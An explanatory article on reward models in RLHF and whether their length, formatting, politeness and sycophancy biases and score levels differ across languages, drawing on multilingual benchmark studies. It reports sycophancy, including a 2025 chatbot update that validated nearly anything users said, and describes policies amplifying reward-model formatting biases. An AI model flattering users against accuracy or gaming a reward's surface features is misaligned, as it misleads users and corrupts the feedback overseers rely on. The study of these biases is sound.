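# Do Reward Model Biases Differ Across Languages and Cultural Registers?

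## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for its biases to differ by language?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score predicting how much people would like the answer. Companies that build chatbots use reward models late in training. A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous amount of it, which makes the model fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then have the language model answer many prompts, score the answers with a reward model, and adjust the language model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the language model being trained the policy.

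The score is a prediction, and its errors follow patterns. Many reward models score answers higher for length, bullet points, bold type, courtesy, and agreement with the user. Researchers have studied such biases mostly in English, as *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) points out. But developers also use reward models on answers in Japanese, Arabic or Hindi, sometimes after training them on English preferences alone. Such a model might apply the biases it learned from English to every language. Those biases might also be weaker in languages that were rare in its training data, or the model might have learned local preferences instead.

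### From preferences to a score

Training a reward model begins with preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers each and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert shows two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and the wavelengths that scatter more, while the other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and in the standard setup the reward model receives only that choice, without a grade or a reason.

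To turn ticks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small output layer to an ordinary language model, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the score. For each pair of answers, the training program computes both scores and then a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when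 the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

This procedure does not separate good reasons for a choice from incidental ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, the training data of several widely used open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. If a reward model's only input were whether an answer used a list, it would fit those pairs best by scoring lists 0.64 points higher, because the formula converts a 0.64-point lead into a 65.5% chance of being chosen.

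A small amount of preference data can be enough to bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example with a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two versions of an answer that differed only in having a list, the model chose the list 51% of the time. When they added pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. They did not vary the language, but a small batch of lopsided pairs in one language could plausibly give a reward model a bias there that it lacks in other languages.

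The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Lambert points out. The two answers in a pair also respond to the same prompt, usually in the same language. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states that comparisons therefore determine the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. So ordinary preference data doesn't determine whether Japanese answers as a group should score above or below English ones. The overall level a reward model gives each language is a by-product of training that annotators didn't choose.

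### From a score to a policy

The policy then trains towards high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started:

objective = average score − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues give. For each prompt,

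new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The reward model affects the policy only through the gaps between its scores for answers to the same prompt. A constant added to all of those scores multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Suppose the original model writes a short answer and a long one equally often, the two are equally good, and the reward model scores the long one 0.8 higher. That gap predicts that readers would mildly prefer the long answer, choosing it 69% of the time. But with β at 0.1, the policy at the exact solution writes the long answer about 3,000 times as often as the short one. With a gap of 0.3, the ratio is about 20 to 1.

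Real training runs don't reach the exact solution, but they do amplify the reward model's biases. Zhang and colleagues started with a Llama 3 chat model that already used a lot of bold type and lists, trained it with biased reward models, and found that it used more of both. They argue that this happens because a policy can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content.

Developers also have simpler ways to use a score. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also trains the policy on the answers it keeps.

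### Three kinds of evaluator

The model described so far is a classifier reward model, which outputs one number and writes no text. Names for this type vary. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards for reinforcement learning, uses "discriminative", and *RightDiff* (2026), which compares many evaluators, uses "scalar". A generative reward model is trained to write out a judgement, often with reasons, before it gives a preference or a score. An LLM judge works in much the same way but without the special training. It is a general language model, such as GPT-4o, prompted to rate or compare answers.

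The literature often does not clearly distinguish generative reward models from LLM judges, and Lambert's textbook puts them under one heading. It reprints an early and influential judge prompt, which instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt also instructs the judge not to let answer length influence its decision, which suggests that judges do not ignore length on their own.

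The kind of evaluator partly determines which language differences can appear. A judge that only picks the better of two answers doesn't score each answer separately, so there is no average score that could be higher in Hindi than in French. If the same judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, its average rating can differ between languages. The judge can favor long or flattering answers in either format.

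### Style biases and register

Length bias means that a longer answer scores higher even when the extra text adds nothing useful. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate it with two answers about the benefits of exercise. One names three benefits in a short sentence, while the other uses several times as many words to cover roughly the same three, adding mentions of jogging, resistance training and cortisol.

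Formatting bias is the same thing for layout, meaning bullet points, numbered lists, bold type, emojis and links. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a given pattern and removed it, making 200 pairs for each pattern. Of two open reward models, FsfairX scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the emoji version higher in 15%, while ArmoRM was close to neutral on lists (50.5%) but scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs. A reward model can therefore have one formatting bias without the others.

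A reward model has a politeness bias if it gives extra credit for courteous wording, such as greetings, thanks, apologies and softened requests, regardless of what the answer contains. This is the least documented of the four biases. Lamparth and colleagues list politeness among the surface features that a reward can depend on, but most measurements use rougher proxies. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts exclamation marks because reward models can favour openings like "Sure!".

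Politeness also involves register, the variety of a language that suits a situation or relationship. Someone who is running late might text a friend "running late, sorry!" but write to a client "Please accept my apologies; I expect to arrive ten minutes after the agreed time." If the messages were swapped, the friend might think something was wrong, and the client might doubt the sender's professionalism. A reward model that always scored the formal message higher would be treating one register as a sign of quality. The formal message is also several times longer, so unless a researcher controls for length, a length bias can look like a politeness bias.

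Sycophancy is agreement with the user, or flattery, at the expense of accuracy. It reached the public on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it three days later because the model was validating nearly anything. The model warmly encouraged a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of the same course that the training run behind the update had looked good on OpenAI's metrics.

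### The biases in good recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models to see whether developers had fixed these biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which applies one training recipe to different base models; one of them led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an older, much weaker model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa. The paper also proposes a way to remove some of the biases from a finished model.

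The test for length bias used grade-school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem came with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a correct answer that a language model had padded to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one as often when the correct answer is padded as when it is concise.

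To test for sycophancy, they kept only the multiple-choice questions where the reward model scored the correct option highest without any suggestion from the user. They then added a line to the user's message suggesting a wrong answer and counted how often that answer scored highest, which ideally would never happen.

To test for overconfidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers and measured how much less often the reward model scored those answers above a wrong answer stated without hedging.

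| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when concise | Picks it when padded | Agrees with the user's wrong answer | Points lost when the correct answer hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% | 27.1 |

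The effect of length has reversed between the old DeBERTa model and the four newer ones. The old model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on these problems, and did well when the correct answer was padded simply because it was long. The newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer is wordy, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. Some of that loss may be fair, since a human reader might also penalize padding, but choosing a wrong answer over a padded correct one is harder to defend.

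The scores of all five models still rise with length on the broader mix of prompts in RewardBench 2, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Longer answers in a general collection may also be better, and a raw correlation can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Careful studies therefore use minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in only one feature.

The best model was still sycophantic on about a quarter of the questions it had just scored correctly. When the user suggested the right answer, four of the five models agreed between 84% and nearly 100% of the time, so agreement and correctness often coincide and are hard to separate. Correct answers lost 22.6 points on average when they were hedged. A hedged wrong answer should beat a blunt one because it misleads less, but on the maths questions the four newer models chose the hedged version less than 6% of the time.

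These tests, none of which compared languages, show that strong reward models still have these biases, and that the size and even the direction of the biases vary from model to model. Showing that a bias is stronger in English than in Korean therefore requires measuring it in both languages on the same model.

### Splitting a score into parts

"The reward model treats Japanese differently" could mean two quite separate things, and a simple sum keeps them apart:

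score = quality + score shift of the language + style effect in that language × amount of the feature

The score should track quality. The score shift is a constant added to the score of every answer in a language, good or bad. The style effect is the number of points that one unit of a feature adds, where a unit might be one doubling of length or the presence of a list. Both can vary by language.

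Suppose a hypothetical reward model has a length effect of 0.8 in English and 0.3 in Japanese. In each language, it scores two answers of quality 2, one of which is one unit longer than the other.

| Invented example | Score of short answer | Score of long answer | Long answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 2.8 | 69% |
| Japanese, no shift | 2.0 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Japanese, shift of 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 57% |

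The gap between 69% and 57% is a difference in preference. Shifting both Japanese scores by 0.5 doesn't change the 57%, because the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other.

The shift is therefore harmless for many purposes. For example, *CroCo* (2026) uses an English-trained reward model to rank answers in other languages. This requires the model to rank answers consistently within each language, but its scores need not be comparable across languages.

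The shift matters when someone compares scores across languages. For example, a filter that accepts every answer scoring above 2.4 would accept the short Japanese answer and block the equally good English one. Zhou and colleagues, who measured real shifts across 23 languages, worry about safety filters for this reason. Rejection sampling has a similar problem. In Lambert's toy example, there are five prompts with four answers each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt represents every prompt, while keeping the five best answers overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. If the omitted prompt were in a low-scoring language, that language would drop out of the training data.

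A policy that can choose its language is a third such case. If it can answer the same prompt in English or Japanese, the shift no longer cancels out, and the short Japanese answer in the example beats the short English one 62% of the time on language alone.

The sum is a simplification. Real length effects may flatten out or reverse, so that the first extra paragraph raises the score and the fifth lowers it. Lamparth and colleagues use a more general version, a weighted sum of surface features plus a remainder, and they stress that the weights depend on the texts used to estimate them as well as on the reward model. A length effect estimated on English chat may therefore differ from one estimated on Japanese exam questions for reasons unrelated to language.

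Score differences are also hard to compare because reward models use different scales. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, the average lead of preferred answers over rejected ones ranged from 0.005 points for DeBERTa to about 20 for one of the Skywork models, so an effect of 0.8 points would be enormous for DeBERTa and trivial for that Skywork model. The same problem could arise between languages within a single model. If a model's scores vary less in a language it has barely learned, every effect in that language will be smaller, including the effect of quality. A small length effect would then be a sign that the model distinguishes poorly between answers in general, rather than that it has only a weak preference for length. Comparing the effect of style with the effect of a known quality difference in each language guards against this mistake.

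### Why the comparison needs a human baseline

To judge whether a reward model is biased towards a style, we need to know how large the style's effect should be. Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased model to give each answer a 50% win rate when two answers differ only in bold type. This assumes that readers don't care about bold type, but some do. Clear layout can make an answer easier to use, and more detailed answers tend to be longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a paper on removing length bias, acknowledges that people often favour more detailed answers and leaves open whether the right correlation between reward and length is zero. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes further and argues that style is intertwined with the information itself.

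The alternative is to compare the models' choices with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 100 answer pairs per feature, then compared the majority vote with the models' choices on the same pairs. The models picked the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. LLM judges picked the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people were split about evenly. The models' choices alone could not have shown that their strong preference for lists mostly matched people's, while their strong preference for sycophancy was far from it.

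Those queries about lists and length were all in English, and the baseline matters even more across languages. Suppose Japanese readers' own length effect is 0.3. The invented reward model would match them if its effect in Japanese were also 0.3. If its effect were 0.8 in both languages, it would look consistent, but its Japanese scores would reflect a foreign norm. If Japanese readers' own effect turned out to be 0.8, a reward model at 0.8 would match them and one at 0.3 would not. So comparing a reward model's effects between languages can't show whether it is faulty. Its effect in each language has to be compared with that of the language's own speakers.

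Human baselines have their own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues note that RLHF aims at the preferences of real-world users but relies on a small group of annotators. A handful of annotators in Tokyo, for example, may not represent Japanese readers in general. Matching human preferences is also not always the goal. If readers enjoy hearing that their mistakes are correct, a reward model that accurately reflects that preference is still harmful. Fein and colleagues therefore judge sycophancy against the correct answer. That is the better standard for questions of fact, while the human baseline suits matters of taste, such as length, layout and courtesy.

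### Measuring length across scripts

Length is hard to measure consistently across languages. Researchers working in English count it in whichever unit is convenient. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses characters, Zhang and colleagues use words, and Bharadwaj and colleagues use tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The choice makes little difference within English, where the counts rise and fall together, but the counts diverge between scripts.

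The sentence "I went to the library yesterday to return a book." has 10 words and 49 characters. A natural Japanese version, 昨日、本を返しに図書館へ行きました。, has 18 characters and no spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces counts it as one word. The Japanese sentence is slightly longer in bytes, the units in which computers store text (54 to 49), because each of its characters takes three bytes in the usual encoding. Token counts depend on the model, and a tokeniser that learned mostly from English tends to split other languages into more pieces.

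A study that reported a length effect per 100 characters would therefore be comparing a couple of English sentences with more than five Japanese ones. The Japanese effect would appear nearly three times as large even if the reward model treated the added content identically. Measuring length proportionally is safer, since "twice as long" means roughly the same thing in any unit. An even safer method is to write the extra material once, translate it, and add it to the answer in each language.

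## Do reward models rank and score the same answers alike in every language?

Strong recent reward models usually prefer the same answer in a pair after translation, at least into widely written languages. The scores they give to single answers are much less stable, and a model can rank answers consistently across languages without scoring them consistently. Testing either kind of consistency requires parallel data, meaning the same prompts and answers in every language, so that differences in content can't explain the results.

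### Ranking translated answers

The usual test set for ranking is based on RewardBench, an English collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, translated it into 23 other languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed items that only make sense in English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon". That left 2,869 pairs per language in four categories. Chat contains ordinary requests. In Chat-Hard, the worse answer is often plausible but misses what the user asked for. Safety tests whether the model favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. Reasoning consists of maths and code.

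Researchers compared the pairwise accuracy of about two dozen models in each language with the same model's accuracy in English. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the better answer higher. LLM judges such as GPT-4 Turbo lost about 3% on average and 6% at worst. Classifier reward models and "implicit" reward models both lost over 8% on average and over 13% at worst. Implicit reward models are policies trained directly on preference data, whose probabilities can serve as scores.

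Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points in Chat and 2.3 in Reasoning. Three models account for most of the Chat drop. Two classifier reward models, URM and BTRM, lost 20.8 and 10.3 points, and the implicit model Tülu 2 lost 20.4, while the seven LLM judges each lost less than 3. In Chat-Hard, all ten models lost accuracy, by 5.6 points on average, and the losses were more even. Accuracy probably fell less in Reasoning because changing the language doesn't change whether a sum or a line of code is correct, while the quality of a chat answer depends on its wording.

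Some of the loss comes from the translation rather than the language. Accuracy was 1 to 3% lower when Gureja and colleagues used NLLB, a weaker open translation model, instead of Google Translate. A clumsy translation can make a good answer worse, and a reward model is then correct to give it a lower score.

The team also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated answers. The speakers agreed with the English labels 80 to 87% of the time at first, and 94 to 98% after the team refined the data. Part of that rise came from discussing Safety pairs, where annotators had often chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The team talked to them and updated the labels to fit what the category was meant to test. The later figures are therefore good evidence that translation preserved RewardBench's rules, but weaker evidence that Hindi speakers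 would have chosen those rules themselves.

### Newer models have narrowed the gap

The 2024 figures are now history. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, ran newer generative models on both the English and the translated benchmark:

| Model | English accuracy | Average over 23 languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.1% | 67.3% | 4.7 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 0.2 |
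| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7% | 88.5% | 1.3 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 91.0% | 88.1% | 2.9 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 1.6 |

The last three rows share a base model. Qwen3-14B has no special training as a judge, R3 learned to judge from English data alone, and mR3 learned from data in 72 languages. English-only training raised accuracy in English and slightly lowered it in other languages, which more than doubled the difference between the two.

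Classifier reward models have improved too. *CroCo* reports an average of 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier whose preference data was all English. GPT-4 Turbo led the 2024 table with 83.5%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an LLM judge from 2026, reached 90.8%.

A difference of one or two points is too small to mean much, because the translated benchmark lacks about a hundred of the English items. The averages also hide weak categories. *M-Prometheus* (2025) reports that in Arabic, GPT-4o picks the better answer 96% of the time in Chat but 67% in Chat-Hard. The benchmark classifies all 23 of its languages as high- or medium-resource, so a good average doesn't show how well a model judges answers in low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Telugu.

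Translated pairs may also be easier than pairs people write from scratch. Nemotron-Multilingual, a 49-billion-parameter generative reward model, scores 89.0% on M-RewardBench but 76.3% on MM-Eval, an 18-language benchmark that isn't a parallel translation. The two benchmarks also differ in content, so the drop can't be attributed to language alone.

### Equal accuracy can hide different verdicts

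If a model is right on 85% of pairs in English and 85% in Korean, its errors could fall on entirely different pairs, and up to 30% of its verdicts would then change with the language. Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement between two sets of verdicts for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

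A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. When chance agreement is 50%, verdicts that match 90% of the time give a kappa of 0.8.

Gureja and colleagues compared each model's English verdicts with its verdicts in every other language, using kappa to measure agreement. No model reached a kappa of 1, which would mean perfect agreement, and more accurate models weren't always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% to 71.8%) but had a lower kappa. Most of the changed verdicts were in the Chat category, which is consistent with the accuracy figures.

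Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many languages by treating the model's verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) used it on five LLM judges across 25 languages and found an average of about 0.3. They gave the judges only correct answers, to keep the content parallel. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will agree with itself nearly always by chance, so its kappa can be low even when its verdicts rarely differ between languages.

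GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to reading-comprehension questions. At that rate, its verdicts in two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance, and its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96%. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers to maths questions, where its kappa of 0.24 corresponds to agreement of about 80%. So GPT-4o was inconsistent across languages, but much less than the kappas suggest.

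Fu and Liu also found that judges were usually less consistent when they gave a grade from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict of correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's kappa on summaries was 0.54 for verdicts and 0.28 for grades.

A judge can be consistent across languages and still often be wrong. The base judge in *When Languages Disagree* (2026) was most consistent on a set of exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but it was right 56% of the time. On a story-completion task, its kappa was 0.24, but it was right 74% of the time.

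*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, November 2026) used a better-balanced test. It paired each multiple-choice question with one right and one wrong answer, and asked three judges to accept or reject each answer in 23 languages, with the instructions always in English. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.95. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B did so 85.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. Jev, a cheap model that outputs the probability of each verdict without writing any text, fell in between at 93.4% and 0.81. Its agreement with English was only 77.5% in Yoruba but 96.8% in Albanian, though the dataset classes both languages as low-resource.

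Language, then, now makes little difference to a leading model's verdicts on questions with a right answer. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-6.1's ratings of open-ended answers are as steady across languages.

### Why pairwise accuracy cannot detect a score shift

A reward model that added a fixed number of points to every Hindi answer would do just as well on M-RewardBench as one that didn't, because the added points cancel out when two Hindi answers are compared.

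Measured score shifts between languages can be large. Zhou and colleagues tested eight evaluators, including Skywork-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter classifier reward model. On one set of Safety answers, its median score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. Even if this 8.6-point difference were a constant added to every Hindi score, with no effect on accuracy, a filter that accepted everything above −20 would accept more than half of the Hindi answers and fewer than half of the English ones.

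Extra points for a language change a reward model's accuracy only when they differ between answers, so that the worse answer in a pair sometimes gains more than the better one. Finding points added equally to every answer requires looking at the scores themselves.

### Scoring the same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues at the University of Cambridge did this for eight evaluators. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* reported the main finding, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, from July 2026, is the fuller version of the same study.

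The study took 100 prompts from each of the four categories of M-RewardBench, in English and 22 other languages, and had eight evaluators score one answer to each prompt, for about 9,200 scores per evaluator. Four of the evaluators were classifier reward models (URM, BTRM, Skywork-Llama and Skywork-Gemma). The other four (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) wrote out a rating from 1 to 5. The study used only the worse answer from each pair, because good answers score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences to show.

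All eight evaluators scored some languages significantly higher than others, and languages with less text available tended to score higher. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's resources and its average score was −0.81. Zhou and colleagues put the four reward models' scores on a common scale, where Greek had the highest average (0.54), followed by Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian, and English had the lowest (−0.54). The judges gave Hindi the highest average rating, 3.71, and Italian the lowest, 3.20, with English close to the bottom at 3.25.

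These languages differ in script as well as resources. The five at the top of the reward models' list all use non-Latin scripts, while Indonesian, a middle-resource language in Latin script, ties with Chinese for second-lowest. With only 23 languages, it's hard to say how much of the pattern comes from the amount of training text and how much from the script.

The scores for English and Ukrainian show what accuracy leaves out. These are the results for Chat:

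| Reward model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Ukrainian | Average score, English | Average score, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM | 98% | 96% | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| URM | 97% | 86% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Skywork-Gemma | 88% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Llama | 99% | 91% | −0.21 | 1.36 |

One unit here is the standard deviation of a model's averages over all languages and categories, not of its scores for single answers. Skywork-Llama ranks answers very accurately in English and nearly as accurately in Ukrainian, but it scores the same poor answers 1.57 units higher in Ukrainian than in the original English. Any threshold between the two averages would pass the average poor answer in Ukrainian and fail it in English. The difference is larger in Safety, where the average is −2.72 in English and −0.75 in Ukrainian. URM is an exception, scoring English slightly higher than Ukrainian in both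 categories.

Zhou and colleagues tested how this affects a filter by setting one threshold for all languages, at the median of all the scores, and measuring the share of answers that passed in each language. The gap in pass rate between the most and least favoured languages, averaged over the four reward models, was 20 percentage points in Reasoning, 34 in Chat, 37 in Safety and 43 in Chat-Hard. The answers were the worse ones in their pairs, so a higher pass rate usually means a more lenient filter, which is most worrying in Safety.

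Zhou and colleagues compare the 43-point gap with pairwise accuracy of over 90%, but this makes the accuracy look better than it is. Their accuracy figures for each language cover Chat and Safety, while the 43-point gap comes from Chat-Hard, where evaluators generally do much worse. Even in Chat, URM picked the better answer 97% of the time in English but 56% of the time in Hebrew, which is close to chance. The 34-point gap in Chat, for models that are mostly 80 to 98% accurate, is safer evidence for the same point.

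### Is it a constant, or a failure to spot bad answers?

Scoring only the worse answers doesn't show why a Greek answer might score higher than its English original. The model may be adding points to everything in Greek, which would be a score shift in the strict sense. Or it may fail to detect the answer's flaws in Greek, which would be a weaker response to quality and would also lower pairwise accuracy.

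The second explanation seems to account for part of the difference. All four reward models are most accurate on Safety in English, so they seem to recognize harmful or needlessly unhelpful answers best in that language. In Chat-Hard, where the worse answers are often subtly off the point, those answers also get their lowest average score in English (−0.82, with Spanish next at −0.35). The same is true in Safety, but the gap is small (−2.15, with Chinese next at −2.03). Results in plain Chat are mixed, with English ranking sixth of the 23 languages for Skywork-Gemma and ninth for URM, but second to last for BTRM and last for Skywork-Llama. Scoring the better answers too would settle the matter, because if their scores also rose in Greek by about the same amount, the shift would be a constant.

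The distinction makes little difference for a safety filter, since a bad answer gets through either way. It does affect the fix, because subtracting points from every Greek answer would not help the model tell good answers from bad ones.

Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as professionally translated, but Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate, followed by human checks and filtering. Translation errors could therefore contribute to the differences, though they would probably lower scores rather than raise them. The judges also received instructions in the language of the answer, so a Hindi answer might be rated highly because of the Hindi instructions rather than the answer itself. However, the classifier reward models showed the same pattern without any instructions.

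Third, the bias may not carry over to the strongest current judges. Zhou and colleagues also found it in two judges they call "frontier", GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, but neither was near the frontier by late 2026.

### Other measurements don't all lean the same way

In November 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, Jev accepted many wrong answers in low-resource languages that it had rejected in English, as Zhou and colleagues would predict. These errors made up 8.25% of its verdicts in those languages, compared with about 2% in languages with more text and 1% for GPT-6.1 in the same low-resource languages. But Qwen3.8-27B mostly made the opposite error, rejecting right answers that it had accepted in English. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong answer and Qwen rejected the right one, although both models had judged both answers correctly in English. Weak knowledge of a language can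 therefore make an evaluator either stricter or more lenient.

Some reward models seem to favour answers in English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested several reward models on questions about cultural common knowledge, keeping each prompt in its original language and presenting the answer in ten languages. Consistency varied widely, and two models tended to favour English answers.

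This contradicts Zhou and colleagues less directly than it appears to. They translated the prompt together with the answer, so an English answer always followed an English prompt. Pairing an English answer with a Thai prompt also tests whether the model penalizes replies in the wrong language. A reward model could give low scores to English conversations and still give high scores to English replies to Thai users.

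Differences may also be small among languages with plenty of text. In *CroCo*, average scores from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B differed by at most about 0.9 points across seven European languages, while scores within each language had a standard deviation of about 6. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that passed 50% of answers in the lowest-scoring language would pass about 56% in the highest-scoring one. However, a language model wrote the answers separately in each language. If its Danish answers were worse than its English ones, for example, a scoring bias towards Danish could have cancelled out the difference in quality.

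### Does uncertainty explain the shift?

Surprisingly, a reward model can score answers more leniently in languages it has learned less well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has no strict standard for good Greek, for example, but has been trained on enough good English writing to detect what an answer lacks.

To test this, they measured how surprising each answer was to the language model that the reward model was built on. A language model gives every token a probability based on the text before it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer adds up minus the logarithm of those probabilities:

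NLL = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. Since the answers have the same meaning in every language, a higher total should reflect a less familiar language rather than harder content.

They used the total because averaging per token can hide the difference when answers in unfamiliar languages take more tokens. For URM's base model, the average total was 9,441 for Hebrew answers, 2.6 times the 3,603 for English ones. The per-token averages were almost the same (33.97 for Hebrew and 33.52 for English).

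Languages with higher totals tended to get higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 with the four reward models pooled, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.67 for the individual models.

However, the per-token figures suggest that the apparent effect of uncertainty could be length bias. If every token contributes about the same amount, the total mostly reflects the number of tokens, which is very roughly 280 for a Hebrew answer and 110 for an English one. A reward model that scored answers higher just for having more tokens would produce the same correlation, even though the Hebrew answers are longer only because of how the tokeniser splits them.

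The figures also look wrong. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a model that guessed among them at random would average 11.8 per token. An average of 33 would mean the base model predicted ordinary text far worse than random guessing, which suggests a calculation error or an unstated unit.

Measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities also support the link. For two of the LLM judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five written judgements of each answer, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated how widely the judgements were spread across the groups. The spread was wider in the languages that the judges rated more highly, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. URM predicts five qualities of an answer, and disagreement among those predictions also rose with the score (0.73). These results make token count an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern,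 but they don't show that uncertainty causes the high scores.

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether uncertainty was enough to account for the differences between languages. For each reward model and category, they fitted three regressions to 2,300 scores:

- score predicted from NLL alone
- score predicted from the language alone
- score predicted from both

How surprising a text is to the model, measured by negative log-likelihood (NLL), does not fully explain why scores differ between languages. Adding the language to NLL significantly improved the prediction of scores in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. The contribution of each factor varies widely. For Skywork-Llama on Chat-Hard, NLL alone accounts for 1.4% of the variation in scores, the language alone for 16.5%, and the two together for 20.5%. For BTRM on Reasoning, NLL accounts for 21.9% and the language for 0.7%.

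NLL does not explain the gap between URM's scores for Arabic and Italian. The two languages have nearly identical average total NLL under URM's base model (4,853 and 4,873), yet URM's average score over the four categories is 0.26 for Arabic and −0.32 for Italian.

A final check compared answers within each language. If surprise raised scores in general, more surprising Greek answers, for example, should score higher than less surprising Greek ones. On Chat-Hard, this held for BTRM in all 23 languages, but URM gave the more surprising answers lower scores in all 23. Uncertainty therefore predicts fairly well which languages a reward model scores higher, but reward models don't consistently score unfamiliar text higher, and some of the shift in scores is associated with the language itself.

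### Subtracting a per-language offset

If part of the shift is a constant, the simplest remedy is to estimate it and take it away. For each language, Zhou and colleagues calculated

offset = average score in the language − average score over all languages

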